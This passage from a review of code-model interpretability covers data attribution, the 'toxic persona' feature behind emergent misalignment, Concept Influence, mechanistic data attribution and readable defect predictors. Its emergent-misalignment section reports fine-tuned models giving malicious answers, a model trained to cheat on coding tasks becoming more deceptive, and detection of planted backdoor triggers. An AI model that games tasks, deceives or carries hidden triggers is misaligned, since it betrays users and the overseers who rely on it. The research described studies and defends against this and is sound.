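Suppose a feature in the classifier responds to `strcpy`, and ablating it removes the flag from `save_name` without affecting other predictions. The researcher then knows that the classifier used this feature to flag `save_name`, but not why training produced it. The training set may have contained many real overflows through `strcpy`, or many harmless functions that call `strcpy` and were wrongly labeled vulnerable. The ablation would give the same result in both cases, but the labels need correcting only in the second.

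Llama has 4,656 language neurons assigned to Python and 315 to Go, while Qwen has 9,400 and 6,110. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* attributes the larger Python groups to stronger activations, but that does not explain why Python activates the models more strongly. Ablation, steering and patching cannot explain it either, because they all begin with a trained network. A researcher would have to change the amount or kind of Go code in the training corpus, retrain the model and check whether the Go neurons still form.

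## Explaining one behaviour from both the data and the internals

Researchers have rarely explained the same behaviour from both a model's training data and its activations. One case they have studied both ways began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that language models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The findings may not apply to models that only write or classify code, because the main model studied, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a general language model and the behaviour to explain is how it answers ordinary questions.

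### The same code with a different request

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They describe the original dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contains a vulnerability. The first of these two lines has such a vulnerability, and the second does the same job safely.

```python
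conn.execute(f"INSERT INTO users VALUES ('{name}')")
conn.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES (?)", (name,))
```

The first line pastes the user's text into a database command, so anyone who types a quotation mark can end the text early and add commands. The second line passes the text separately, so the database never treats it as a command.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on control datasets. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), these models did not give the harmful answers after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The educational control is more informative because it shows that the effect depends on the request as well as the vulnerable code. Writing the first line above for a security class gives the user what they wanted, but writing it in response to a request for a sign-up form puts an unsuspecting user at risk.

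The control doesn't show whether the educational examples created no harmful tendency or created one that appears only when a prompt mentions teaching. The second is a real possibility, since *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which reuses Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure code unchanged, proposes eliciting a trait during training to suppress it later. Putting the educational wording before the unrelated questions would help distinguish the two.

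The strength of the effect varies with the model and the data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for code, were the most affected. Wang and colleagues found that bad advice on health, law or car maintenance made GPT-4o more malicious than insecure code did. They attribute this to how they generated the advice. When they mixed secure and insecure code in different proportions, the harmful answers were still mild at 75% insecure code. With subtly wrong health advice, 25% of the training examples was enough to produce the effect.

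### What changed inside GPT-4o

To find the internal cause, the OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features. They asked the model 44 questions likely to draw harmful answers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, both before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most increased malicious answers while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

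The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's restrictions by giving it a character to play. Adding its direction to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

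The team chose these features because steering with them produced harmful answers, so that result needs a control. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, for open models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal and security advice. They steered three models with 50 features drawn at random from the pool that had shifted most. On average, a random feature at its best setting made 0.06% to 0.20% of answers malicious, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen by their descriptions. However, only a fifth of the chosen features had a clear effect, and how much a feature had risen did not predict the effect of steering with it.

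Suppressing a behaviour by subtracting a feature is better evidence that a fine-tuned model relies on that feature than producing the behaviour with it. Subtracting one feature lowered the rate of malicious answers in Gemma 2 to about 1%. But subtracting the features that were best at producing such answers in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove the answers. So a feature that can cause a behaviour may not be the one through which fine-tuning caused it.

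Further training quickly reversed the effect in GPT-4o. After 35 steps with four secure code examples each, only 0.1% of answers were malicious, and this was a single ambiguous answer. That makes 140 examples, although the paper's text gives 120 and its summary table 200. Training on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of questions, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

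### What each explanation predicts

The data explanation is that the model learns from answers that harm the person who asked. The internal explanation is that the model learned malicious characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because they make the insecure code more probable. Each explanation leads to predictions that the other doesn't address.

| Experiment | Data explanation | Internal explanation | Result |
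|---|---|---|---|
| Present the insecure code as educational | No harmful answers | No prediction without measuring the feature | No harmful answers |
| Subtract the toxic persona direction after fine-tuning | No prediction | Fewer harmful answers | Fewer harmful answers |
| Make only 5% of the examples insecure | No prediction about activations | The feature may rise before the answers change | The feature rose, and the answers did not change |

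The last result could make the feature an early warning, as Wang and colleagues suggest. It also shows that a rise in the feature's activity is not always enough to change behaviour. In a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks, they also found that the toxic persona feature was more active but the model gave no malicious answers on the main test. That model did become more deceptive in other tests.

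One could connect the two explanations by training a model on the educational version and measuring the toxic persona feature. If the feature stays low, both explanations fit, and the request could prevent harmful answers by keeping the feature low. If it rises as much as it does after training on the original dataset, the feature cannot explain why only one of the two models gives harmful answers.

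A third explanation, from the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. The OpenAI team tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad advice and insecure code affected it about as much as the ordinary version. Losing refusal training therefore cannot be the whole cause, although this version had still learned to be a helpful assistant.

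### From features to web documents

If the malicious characters come from pretraining, the models must have learned them from some documents. Vetter and colleagues looked for such documents in a comparable open corpus, because the models' own training corpora are not public. They ran a million web pages through each model and ranked them by a feature's average strength. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

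This ranking, like WheaCha's search for similar methods in the training data, does not show that the material it finds shaped the model. Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on the retrieved pages, which strengthened 21 of the 23 features tested. For three features, they also turned the pages into questions and answers, keeping the content and tone of the human-written text. The highest rate of malicious answers among the resulting models was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

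When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent. Random pages rewritten the same way led to a rate of 4.0%, so the subject matter contributed. But either the format or the phrasing of model-written text must also contribute, and the experiment does not separate the two. It also does not show which documents created the features. That would require adding or removing documents during pretraining, which the researchers could not afford.

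### Influence on a concept

An ordinary influence score concerns the loss on one particular answer, which contains much besides the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with the strength of an internal concept. Let v be the concept's direction and a(x) the activation at some layer for input x. The strength of the concept is

f(x) = v · a(x)

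Putting f in place of the test loss in the influence function gives

influence of z on the concept ≈ −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive number means that more weight on z strengthens the concept. The direction can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a comparison of activations.

A hypothetical model with two weights shows why the rankings can differ. The first weight controls legal wording, the second controls malice, and H is the identity matrix. A malicious answer full of legal terms has loss gradient (3, 1), and the malice concept has gradient (0, −1).

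| Training example | Its gradient | Change in loss on the answer | Change in the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text about tax law | (2, 0) | −6 | 0 |
| Malicious advice in everyday words | (0, 2) | −2 | +2 |

The ordinary score ranks the tax text first because that text most increases the probability of the answer, while the concept score picks out the malicious advice. Kowal and colleagues report a similar real case, in which a model's advice on revenge mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. They grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder features. Ordinary influence ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking higher, while Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime higher.

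The better focus does not save any computation. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, not counting the work of approximating the inverse Hessian. The speed-up in the paper comes from cruder substitutes. One of them, which the researchers call projection difference, took 142 seconds. It measures how much more strongly the training answer activates the concept than the model's own answer to the same prompt does:

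v · [a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's answer)]

The fastest takes 57 seconds and uses only the first of these two activations. It measures whether an example expresses the concept, but not whether training on the example would change anything.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. They then removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, trained again, and had a language model rate how "evil" the answers were from 0 to 100. For Qwen's evil score, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user, the projection difference did better on two of them.

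One of the four datasets contains insecure code, so the method has been tried on code, but the effect was weak. Training on the whole dataset gave Qwen an evil score of about 1 and had no effect on Llama. This is unsurprising, because only half of the examples were insecure, and GPT-4o was only mildly affected when 75% were. Training Qwen on only the highest-scoring examples raised its evil score about tenfold, but some of that increase may have come from the higher share of insecure code. Training on a random sample of the same size from the insecure half would show how much the ranking added.

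On real conversations written by people, the fastest substitute did best. Training on the 5% of the data it selected made the model as good at following instructions as training on the full dataset did, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. Looking for the concept in harmful examples may be enough when they express it openly, but this shortcut sometimes failed completely on flawed mathematics, where the harm is less visible.

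### Influence on one part of a network

Concept Influence starts from a direction in the activations, whereas *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) starts from a component, such as an attention head. An attention head is a part of a layer that determines which earlier tokens to draw information from. The method replaces the influence function's test loss with a score for how well the component does its job, and computes all gradients and the Hessian only over that component's weights.

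Chen and colleagues' main example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a program contains `strcpy(buf, name)` and later `strcpy(` again, an induction head makes `buf` more likely to come next. To score a head, they feed the model repeated blocks of random tokens and add up how much the head's output favours the token that followed the current one last time. Because the tokens are random, the score does not depend on familiar phrases.

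The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored the influence of all the training data from the period when the heads form. They then repeated that part of the training, either leaving out or duplicating the most influential samples, which were at most 10% of the total. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the data and the random seeds. Leaving the samples out delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The same changes to randomly chosen samples had almost no effect.

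Changing the data therefore changed the component, an effect that neither retrieval nor steering can show. The heads ended up about equally strong with or without the influential samples, although Chen and colleagues call those samples necessary for the heads to develop. Induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples during part of the period. The influential samples affect how fast an induction head forms more than whether it forms, presumably because repetition is so common in ordinary text.

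Most of the samples are highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe these patterns and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. On the largest model, patterns found with the smallest model worked better than patterns found with the largest model itself. Matlin and colleagues argue for turning rankings into reusable rules like this, although here the rule applies to a part of the network and not to its general ability.

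The models' use of earlier context also improved or worsened along with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support learning from examples in a prompt. But repetitive text could improve the heads and the use of context separately, and they acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible.

A component's effect on the output can also change while the component itself works as before. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) therefore separates a training pair's effect on a feature's activity from its effect on the probability of refusing a request. For a feature that responds to requests about religious and ethnic groups, harmful and harmless training pairs changed the feature's activity about equally, but the harmful pairs made refusal more likely than the harmless ones did. The same separation could show whether training on insecure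 code makes the toxic persona feature more active or makes the model's answers more sensitive to it.

Influence scores can also compare mechanisms without any training data. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record the loss on a new input and on trusted examples. If the losses rise and fall together, the new input and the trusted examples probably depend on the same weights; otherwise, the output may come from an unusual mechanism. The method detected hidden triggers planted in language models with an AUC above 0.98. It flags unusual mechanisms but does not identify them or the data behind them.

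### What is missing for code models

Kowal and colleagues traced malice and flattery in general conversation to insecure code. They did not trace a property of code, such as an unbounded copy. In Mechanistic Data Attribution, code appears only among the influential samples, such as a PHP function that checks an object's type. That paper also applies its method to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but does not retrain them, so the evidence that the data change the component comes from much smaller models.

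The method could still help to explain the Go neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, because a researcher could use its scores to choose which training files to remove before retraining, and remove the same amount of randomly chosen Go code in a control run. Llama's training corpus is not public, so the experiment would have to begin with an open model such as Pythia or OLMo and a new search for neurons that specialise in Go.

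## Comparing transparent classical models with deep networks

For some tasks, a researcher can train a transparent model, such as a short decision tree, instead of training a deep network and then working out why it produces its outputs. Whether this is a good choice depends on how much less accurate the simpler model is and how much a reader learns from it.

### The case for readable models

*Explainable Software Analytics* (Dam, Tran and Ghose, 2018) argues that explainability is as important as accuracy when a model advises programmers. Good test scores don't guarantee good predictions on future code, so a team has reason to distrust a warning it can't check. A developer also needs to know why the model flagged a file to decide what to fix. A short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a linear model (a weighted sum of features) shows how it reached its prediction, so no second method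 is needed to reconstruct the reason.

Dam and colleagues expect simple models to lose some accuracy, and suggest searching for models that balance simplicity and accuracy. They also consider it useful to explain complex models with methods such as LIME. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects both positions for decisions with serious consequences.

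Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation could replace the black box, so one that is used alongside it must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misdescribes one prediction in ten. The two models may also make the same predictions using different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race because a linear model it built to imitate COMPAS did. But race correlates with age and criminal history in this data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

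This argument works against models that imitate the network, but it doesn't cover experiments on the network itself. If renaming `buf` removes the flag from `save_name`, we learn a fact about the network without using a second model. However, such facts reveal only parts of the network's decision procedure, while a reader can see the whole procedure of a short tree.

Rudin also calls the supposed loss of accuracy a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. A list of three rules predicts rearrest in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. The data in these examples resemble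 datasets that describe each file by its length, complexity and history, but not functions given as sequences of tokens.

Readable models take more work to build. Rudin describes the goal as minimising

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

Suppose a tree with 5 leaves misclassifies 20% of the examples and a tree with 50 leaves misclassifies 12%. If λ is 0.01, adding λ times the number of leaves to the error rate gives totals of 0.25 and 0.62, so the small tree is better. If λ is 0.001, the totals are 0.205 and 0.17, so the large tree is better. The data can't determine λ, because λ expresses how much accuracy a team will give up for a smaller tree. Finding the best tree is computationally hard, so many programs choose the tree's questions one at a time and may miss a better combination.

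Rudin considers the effort worthwhile when errors have serious consequences, and discusses a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also distinguishes high-stakes from low-stakes uses, and counts online advertising as low-stakes. Among code models, one that suggests lines for a programmer to read before accepting is usually low-stakes, while a detector that clears medical device software is high-stakes.

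### Building a fast-and-frugal tree

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018) borrowed an especially small model from psychology, the fast-and-frugal tree, in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*. At least one of the two answers to each question in the tree leads immediately to a decision, so each line can be read as a separate rule. The invented table below is enough to build such a tree.

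| File | Lines | Recent changes | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9 | Yes |
| B | 300 | 14 | Yes |
| C | 100 | 12 | No |
| D | 80 | 8 | No |
| E | 800 | 2 | No |
| F | 700 | 4 | No |
| G | 600 | 1 | No |
| H | 200 | 3 | No |

The program first splits each column at its median, which is 450 lines and 6 changes. It then treats each half as a possible rule and scores it. One of the scores that Chen and colleagues use is the distance from a perfect rule, which would catch every defective file and flag no clean one:

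distance = √( [(1 − recall)² + (false alarm rate)²] / 2 )

The false alarm rate is the share of clean files that the rule flags. Flagging files with more than 6 changes catches both defective files but also flags two of the six clean ones, so the distance is √(0.33² / 2) = 0.24. Flagging files with more than 450 lines catches only one defective file, A, and flags three clean ones, so the distance is 0.50. The program therefore tests the number of changes first.

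It must also decide which files leave the tree at this point. Suppose it labels the rarely changed files clean. A, B, C and D remain, and the program repeats the procedure with their medians, 200 lines and 10.5 changes. Length now separates the defective files from the clean ones perfectly. The tree stops after this question, so the last group gets the opposite label:

```
if changes <= 6:      clean
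else if lines > 200:  defective
else:                 clean
```

The program could instead have labelled the often-changed files defective. C and D would then have left the tree as false alarms, and no later question could have relabelled them clean. The four remaining files are all clean, but the second question would still have labelled two of them defective. That tree's distance is 0.47, compared with 0 for the tree above. The program builds a tree for every combination of exits and keeps the one with the best score on the training data. Chen and colleagues use four questions, which gives 2⁴ = 16 trees.

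Suppose `login.c` has 340 lines and 11 recent changes. The tree labels it defective because it has more than 6 changes and more than 200 lines. Dam and colleagues note that people may also ask why one file is defective while another is clean. If the other file has 340 lines and 5 changes, the labels differ because of the number of changes. The tree doesn't check the second file's length, and no other property of either file affected the labels. But these reasons explain the prediction rather than the defect. Splitting `login.c` into two files of 170 lines would remove the warning without repairing anything.

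Chen and colleagues tested the method on ten Java projects, training it on earlier versions to predict defects in a later one. With very few exceptions, the method's trees did better than logistic regression, naive Bayes, a clustering method and a support vector machine. They also did better in 43 of 56 comparisons on a second task, predicting how long GitHub issues would stay open. None of the other methods was a deep network. The comparison also favored the trees, because the method selected each tree by the same kind of score that the researchers used for the final evaluation, whereas they used that score only to grade the other methods.

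The researchers also wanted developers to be able to act on the rules. Many of the measurements hardly change from one version of a project to the next, so advice to alter them is of little use. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the measurements that changed most often, the trees' scores changed little, while the scores of several competing methods varied widely.

### Cheap models against deep networks

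Two members of that team, Fu and Menzies, had already criticised a different uneven comparison in *Easy over Hard* (2017). In 2016, other researchers had trained a deep network to classify pairs of Stack Overflow questions as duplicates, directly linked, indirectly linked or unrelated. The network's average F1 was 84%, against 66% for a support vector machine, which separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Fu and Menzies searched for better settings for the support vector machine by starting with random settings, combining them into new ones and keeping those that worked better. This raised its average F1 to 90%. The whole process took 10 minutes, compared with 14 hours for the network.

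Fu and Menzies copied the network's scores from the earlier paper and did not tune the network. Tuning the support vector machine also explains only part of the result. On indirectly linked questions, the support vector machine beat the network before tuning, with an F1 of 87.3% against 80.5%. On duplicates, the network remained slightly ahead.

*On Using Machine Learning to Identify Knowledge in API Reference Documentation* (2019) followed their advice on a different task, identifying the kinds of knowledge in a programming library's documentation. The better method depended on the kind of knowledge. When a passage could have several labels, deep learning did better on every reported measure.

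*Old but Gold* (Yedida, Yang and Menzies, 2021) compares deep networks with a small, carefully tuned neural network. Its vulnerability detection tests used two projects from the Devign dataset. The small network matched the original Devign detector's F1 on one project and scored seven points lower on the other. Its F1 of 67% on the second project is barely above the score from flagging every function in Devign as vulnerable. Logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees, did worse on both projects, with a best F1 of 59% and 52%.

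The older methods did better on a second task, predicting how long an issue would stay open. Yedida and colleagues divided the waiting times into two to nine classes for each of three projects, which gave 15 comparisons. In all 15, the better of tuned logistic regression and tuned random forests was more accurate than DeepTriage, a deep network from 2019. The small network also beat DeepTriage every time. The researchers didn't tune DeepTriage because that would have taken years of computing time. The result is useful to a team with limited computing power, but it doesn't show which method would be best with equal tuning.

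| Task and measure | Deep network | Cheaper model | Input to the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relate Stack Overflow questions (F1) | 84% | 90%, support vector machine | Sums of word vectors |
| Find vulnerable functions in qemu (F1) | 73% | 73%, small network | Numbers from another network |
| Find vulnerable functions in ffmpeg (F1) | 74% | 67%, small network | Numbers from another network |
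| Predict issue closing time, two classes (accuracy) | 61–67% | 68–70%, small network | Issue records and word vectors |

The models in this table that need less compute are not readable. For the Stack Overflow task, a program replaced every word with 200 numbers and added these up over the whole text, and a developer learns nothing from a rule about the 57th sum. For the vulnerability task, one network converted the code into numbers and another compressed them, so even a linear model built on the result would be meaningless to a reader. Dam and colleagues call support vector machines black boxes, yet they cite Fu and Menzies' result as an example of improving simple models. Even the word-count classifier that did well on BigVul is hard to read, because it combines so many trees.

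These comparisons include no large language models and no deep networks newer than 2019, so they don't show how a readable model would compare with current systems. In vulnerability detection, language models score near chance on paired benchmarks. A decision tree that uses only code length and complexity would probably do badly there too, because a repair that adds one length check hardly changes either measure.

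### What a reader may still miss

A linear model's coefficients can mislead even when the features are familiar. Dam and colleagues point out that complexity can be positively or negatively associated with defects, depending on which other features the model includes. The invented data below illustrate this, with complexity measured as the number of independent paths through the code.

| File | Lines | Complexity | Defects |
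|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 200 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 400 | 3 | 5 |
| S | 500 | 3 | 7 |

If complexity is the only feature, the best linear model is

defects = 2 × complexity

Adding length gives a model that fits perfectly but has the opposite sign:

defects = 2 × (lines / 100) − complexity

A developer who reads the single-feature model would try to simplify the code, while one who reads the other might conclude that complexity prevents defects. Both coefficients are correct. The positive one compares complex files with simple ones, which are also shorter here, while the negative one compares files of the same length. AutoSpearman, a method from 2018, deals with such correlated measurements before training. But if a researcher removes length because it is closely correlated with complexity, the complexity coefficient reflects both, and the reader has to know that.

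Trees have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues show three fast-and-frugal trees built from data on log4j, a Java logging library. One first labels a class clean if its coupling, a measure of how much it relies on other classes, is 4 or less, while another first labels a class defective if its coupling is below 4. The trees have different exits, and the method keeps the one with the best training score. A developer who sees only that tree gets a clear rule but can't tell that the opposite rule was also a candidate.

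Dam and colleagues also concede that large trees are hard to understand. Rudin replies that each explanation can be short even if the whole model is large, because one prediction may depend on only a few conditions. Short explanations help a developer who wants to know about one file, but an auditor looking for strange rules would still have to read the whole tree. Engineered features also make rules harder to interpret. A rule might depend on TF-IDF, which weights a word's frequency by its rarity in other documents. A developer can read the threshold in such a rule but may not know what change to the file would cross it.

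A readable model can also rely on a spurious feature. Rudin describes a medical network that responded to the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's health. She says this would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model. That is plausible when the feature is so obviously irrelevant. A security engineer would probably also notice if a decision tree for detecting vulnerabilities labelled every function containing the condition `0==1` as safe.

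A rule about recent changes would raise less suspicion. The labels in Chen and colleagues' data record known defects from bug trackers. Suppose users report more defects in the parts of a program they use most, and developers also change those parts most often. A tree could then learn which files attract bug reports. Readers can see from the tree that it uses the number of changes, but to find out what that number stands for, they have to examine how the dataset builders collected the labels.

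### Where readable features come from

A short rule is possible only if someone supplies the right features. Sepioło and Ligęza (2025), in *Symbolic vs Black-Box Explanations*, demonstrated this with quadratic equations, ax² + bx + c = 0. The number of real solutions depends on whether b² − 4ac is positive, zero or negative. They trained a random forest to predict this number from a, b and c, and applied LIME and SHAP. The two methods sometimes identified different coefficients as important, and neither revealed the formula b² − 4ac.

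The researchers then used a program that evolves readable formulas by changing candidate formulas and keeping those that fit better. It found b² − 4ac, and a three-way rule based on its value classified every example correctly. The readable model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had given the program a grammar containing the operations and constants it needed, and had passed the formula's result to the final classifier as a new variable. Sepioło and Ligęza acknowledge that designing such a grammar takes domain expertise.

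Finding buffer overflows presents the same difficulty. If a table listed the number of bytes each function copies and the room available, a one-line rule would be enough:

```
if bytes_copied > buffer_size: vulnerable
```

For `save_name`, filling in the first column requires knowing how long a name the callers can pass. The hard part is the program analysis that finds this length, and the readable model only makes the comparison. VIPer's explicit rules work in much the same way. Shortcuts, by contrast, are easy to put in a table, since counting how often `buf` occurs takes no program analysis.

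### Training a network and a tree together

Some researchers want to keep the network's accuracy and still have a tree to read. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation*, trained a convolutional network to predict defects and a tree to explain it at the same time. In the usual procedure, knowledge distillation, the network's weights stay fixed while the tree learns to imitate it. Here, training reduces a combined loss:

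loss = 1.4 × (network's errors) + 0.6 × (tree's errors) + 0.5 × (mismatch in probabilities) + 0.8 × (mismatch in scores)

The last two terms depend on both models, so the network also shifts towards decisions that the tree can reproduce. This partly answers Rudin's objection, because the researchers train the network to suit its explanation. The last term, as printed, compares the two models' final scores before conversion to probabilities, although Xu and colleagues describe it as aligning the features the models extract. The loss therefore doesn't directly require the tree to reach its decisions in the same way as the network.

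On 20 defect datasets, the tree agreed with the network on 86% of cases on average, compared with 72% for LIME's simple models. In the other 14%, the tree explains a label that the network didn't give. High agreement is easy to reach where defects are rare. In the PC2 dataset, only 0.4% of the examples are defective, so two models that label everything clean would agree completely. In the synapse dataset, where a third are defective, the tree and the network agreed on 58% of cases.

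Ten repeated explanations from the tree always had the same top features, while LIME's overlapped by 65% on average. This consistency is useful, but it arises because the tree is fixed after training, so it doesn't show that the tree describes the network accurately.

The tree is also harder to read than a fast-and-frugal tree. Each node combines all the features in a weighted sum, then uses a function σ to turn it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

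P(right) = σ(w · x + b)

With 16 features and four levels of questions, a full tree has 15 nodes and 240 feature weights. Xu and colleagues show only one feature per node in their printed example, which makes it much easier to follow but leaves out most of the calculation.

Joint training raised the network's average F1 from 67% to 77%, while AutoSpearman, included as an interpretable alternative, reached 75%. The two-point gap may not be real, because the table probably contains a copying error. It gives the jointly trained network the same two scores on each of four NASA datasets, which is very unlikely when the share of defective examples in them ranges from 0.4% to 21%. Without those four datasets, the network averages 74.8% and AutoSpearman 74.6%. If the other scores are right, this near tie supports Rudin's claim for the kind of structured data she had in mind, and a team could use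 the interpretable predictor without training a network.

### Why code generators have no readable counterpart

A defect predictor can be short because it reduces each file to a few chosen measurements and returns one of two labels. A code generator has to choose every token of a function, and each choice may depend on any earlier token or any word of the request, so no short table of features contains enough information.

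A fairly transparent model for predicting code does exist. An n-gram model counts which token followed each short sequence of tokens in the training corpus. Suppose `strcpy(` occurs 1,000 times and `buf` comes next in 300 of them. In its simplest form, the model gives `buf` a probability of

300 / 1,000 = 30%

The reason for this prediction is completely visible, and a programmer could look up all 300 occurrences. Leave-one-out retraining is also trivial. Deleting one occurrence changes the probability to 299 / 999, or 29.93%, which gives its exact influence.

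In 2017, a transparent classical model could still compete with deep networks. *Deep Learning in Software Engineering* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which an n-gram model adapted to software beat two types of neural network, RNNs and LSTMs, at suggesting how to continue existing code. But that task is much easier than writing a whole function from a request in English.

The counts are no longer enough when a prediction depends on more context. In `save_name`, the buffer's size is five tokens before `buf` in the call to `strcpy`. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ possible sequences of five tokens, and even the largest corpus contains only a tiny fraction of them. A model that relies on exact counts has no basis for a prediction when a sequence is new. Practical n-gram models fall back on shorter sequences, but these again leave out the buffer's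 size.

A neural network can handle new sequences by giving similar contexts similar internal representations. For example, it can treat `char buf[24]` and `char name[32]` as related even if the rest of the code is unfamiliar. This makes the network useful for writing code, but these representations replace the visible counts with thousands of numbers per token.

A team can still use a readable classifier, such as a fast-and-frugal tree, to check generated code. If the tree flags a file, the programmer can see which measurements triggered the warning, but the tree doesn't show why the generator wrote the code that way.

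## What user studies show about the explanations

Suppose a programmer sees the flag on `save_name` with the call to `strcpy` highlighted. She may find the highlighting helpful, she may be able to predict what the classifier will do, such as whether it will still flag the function after she renames `buf`, and she may make a better decision about whether to change the code. One of these outcomes can occur without the others. If the classifier actually responds to the name `buf`, the highlighting will seem sensible to her and lead her to the wrong prediction, but she will still be right to fix the function.

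Most of the evidence on explanations of code models consists of ratings, which measure only whether people like an explanation. Testing the other two outcomes requires a task with a known correct answer.

| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 32 data scientists | Rate training examples shown as explanations | A simpler search | 3.1–4.7 out of 5, against 1.2–2.1 |
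| Cito and colleagues | 3 engineers and research scientists | Rate explanations and judge 30 predictions | None | 25 explanations useful, 26 judgements correct |
| Vitale and colleagues | 37, mostly students | Rate six highlighted examples | None | Median of 4 out of 5 |
| Khati and colleagues | 37 | Assess the explanations and give their own reasons | The model's reasons | Informative and readable, but little overlap |

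### What the ratings measure

Data scientists from one company, who had all developed machine-learning models for at least two years, evaluated WheaCha's search for similar training methods. Each participant saw four methods whose names a model had predicted. With each one, they saw the five training methods with the most similar "wheat" (the part of a method that decides the prediction) and, for comparison, the five that were most similar as a whole. They then rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

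| Statement | Search by wheat | Search by whole method |
|---|---|---|
| The examples have a similar structure | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| The explanations are accurate | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| They give insight into how the model works | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| I would feel comfortable using the model with them | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| They help a designer debug and improve the model | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Participants could see whether two methods looked alike, but not whether the model had learned from either. Wang and colleagues had told them beforehand that the technique finds the programs from which the model learned its prediction. For the second statement, participants also had to judge accuracy "given the similarity of the structure". So the score of 4.5 probably reflects resemblance and trust in the researchers' description. One could check this by mixing in equally similar methods from a project the model was never trained on.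 If participants rated those just as highly, their ratings would not be evidence of what had influenced the model.

The paper reports a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and interprets it as the probability that the technique has no influence on "classification accuracy". A p-value isn't the probability that a technique has no effect, and the participants didn't classify anything. The test supports only the claim that they rated one search higher than the other.

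The lowest score, for comfort in using the model, may be the most informative. In interviews afterwards, participants who had given low scores said that even an accurate explanation helps little when the model seems to rely on almost random features of the text. One said that users would still have to read the rest of the program. These participants had learned from the explanations that they shouldn't trust the model. A good explanation of a bad model should make people less comfortable using it, so a low comfort score doesn't necessarily mean the explanations failed.

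The FeatureSHAP survey included no comparison. Vitale and colleagues recruited 37 people from their own academic network and called them practitioners, but 18 were PhD students, eight were master's students and only seven worked in industry. Everyone rated the same six examples, three of generated code and three of code summaries, all written by GPT-4.1-nano. Colours and percentages showed how much each part of the input had contributed to the output. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both "faithfulness" and usefulness, although one code generation example received a median of 3 for faithfulness.

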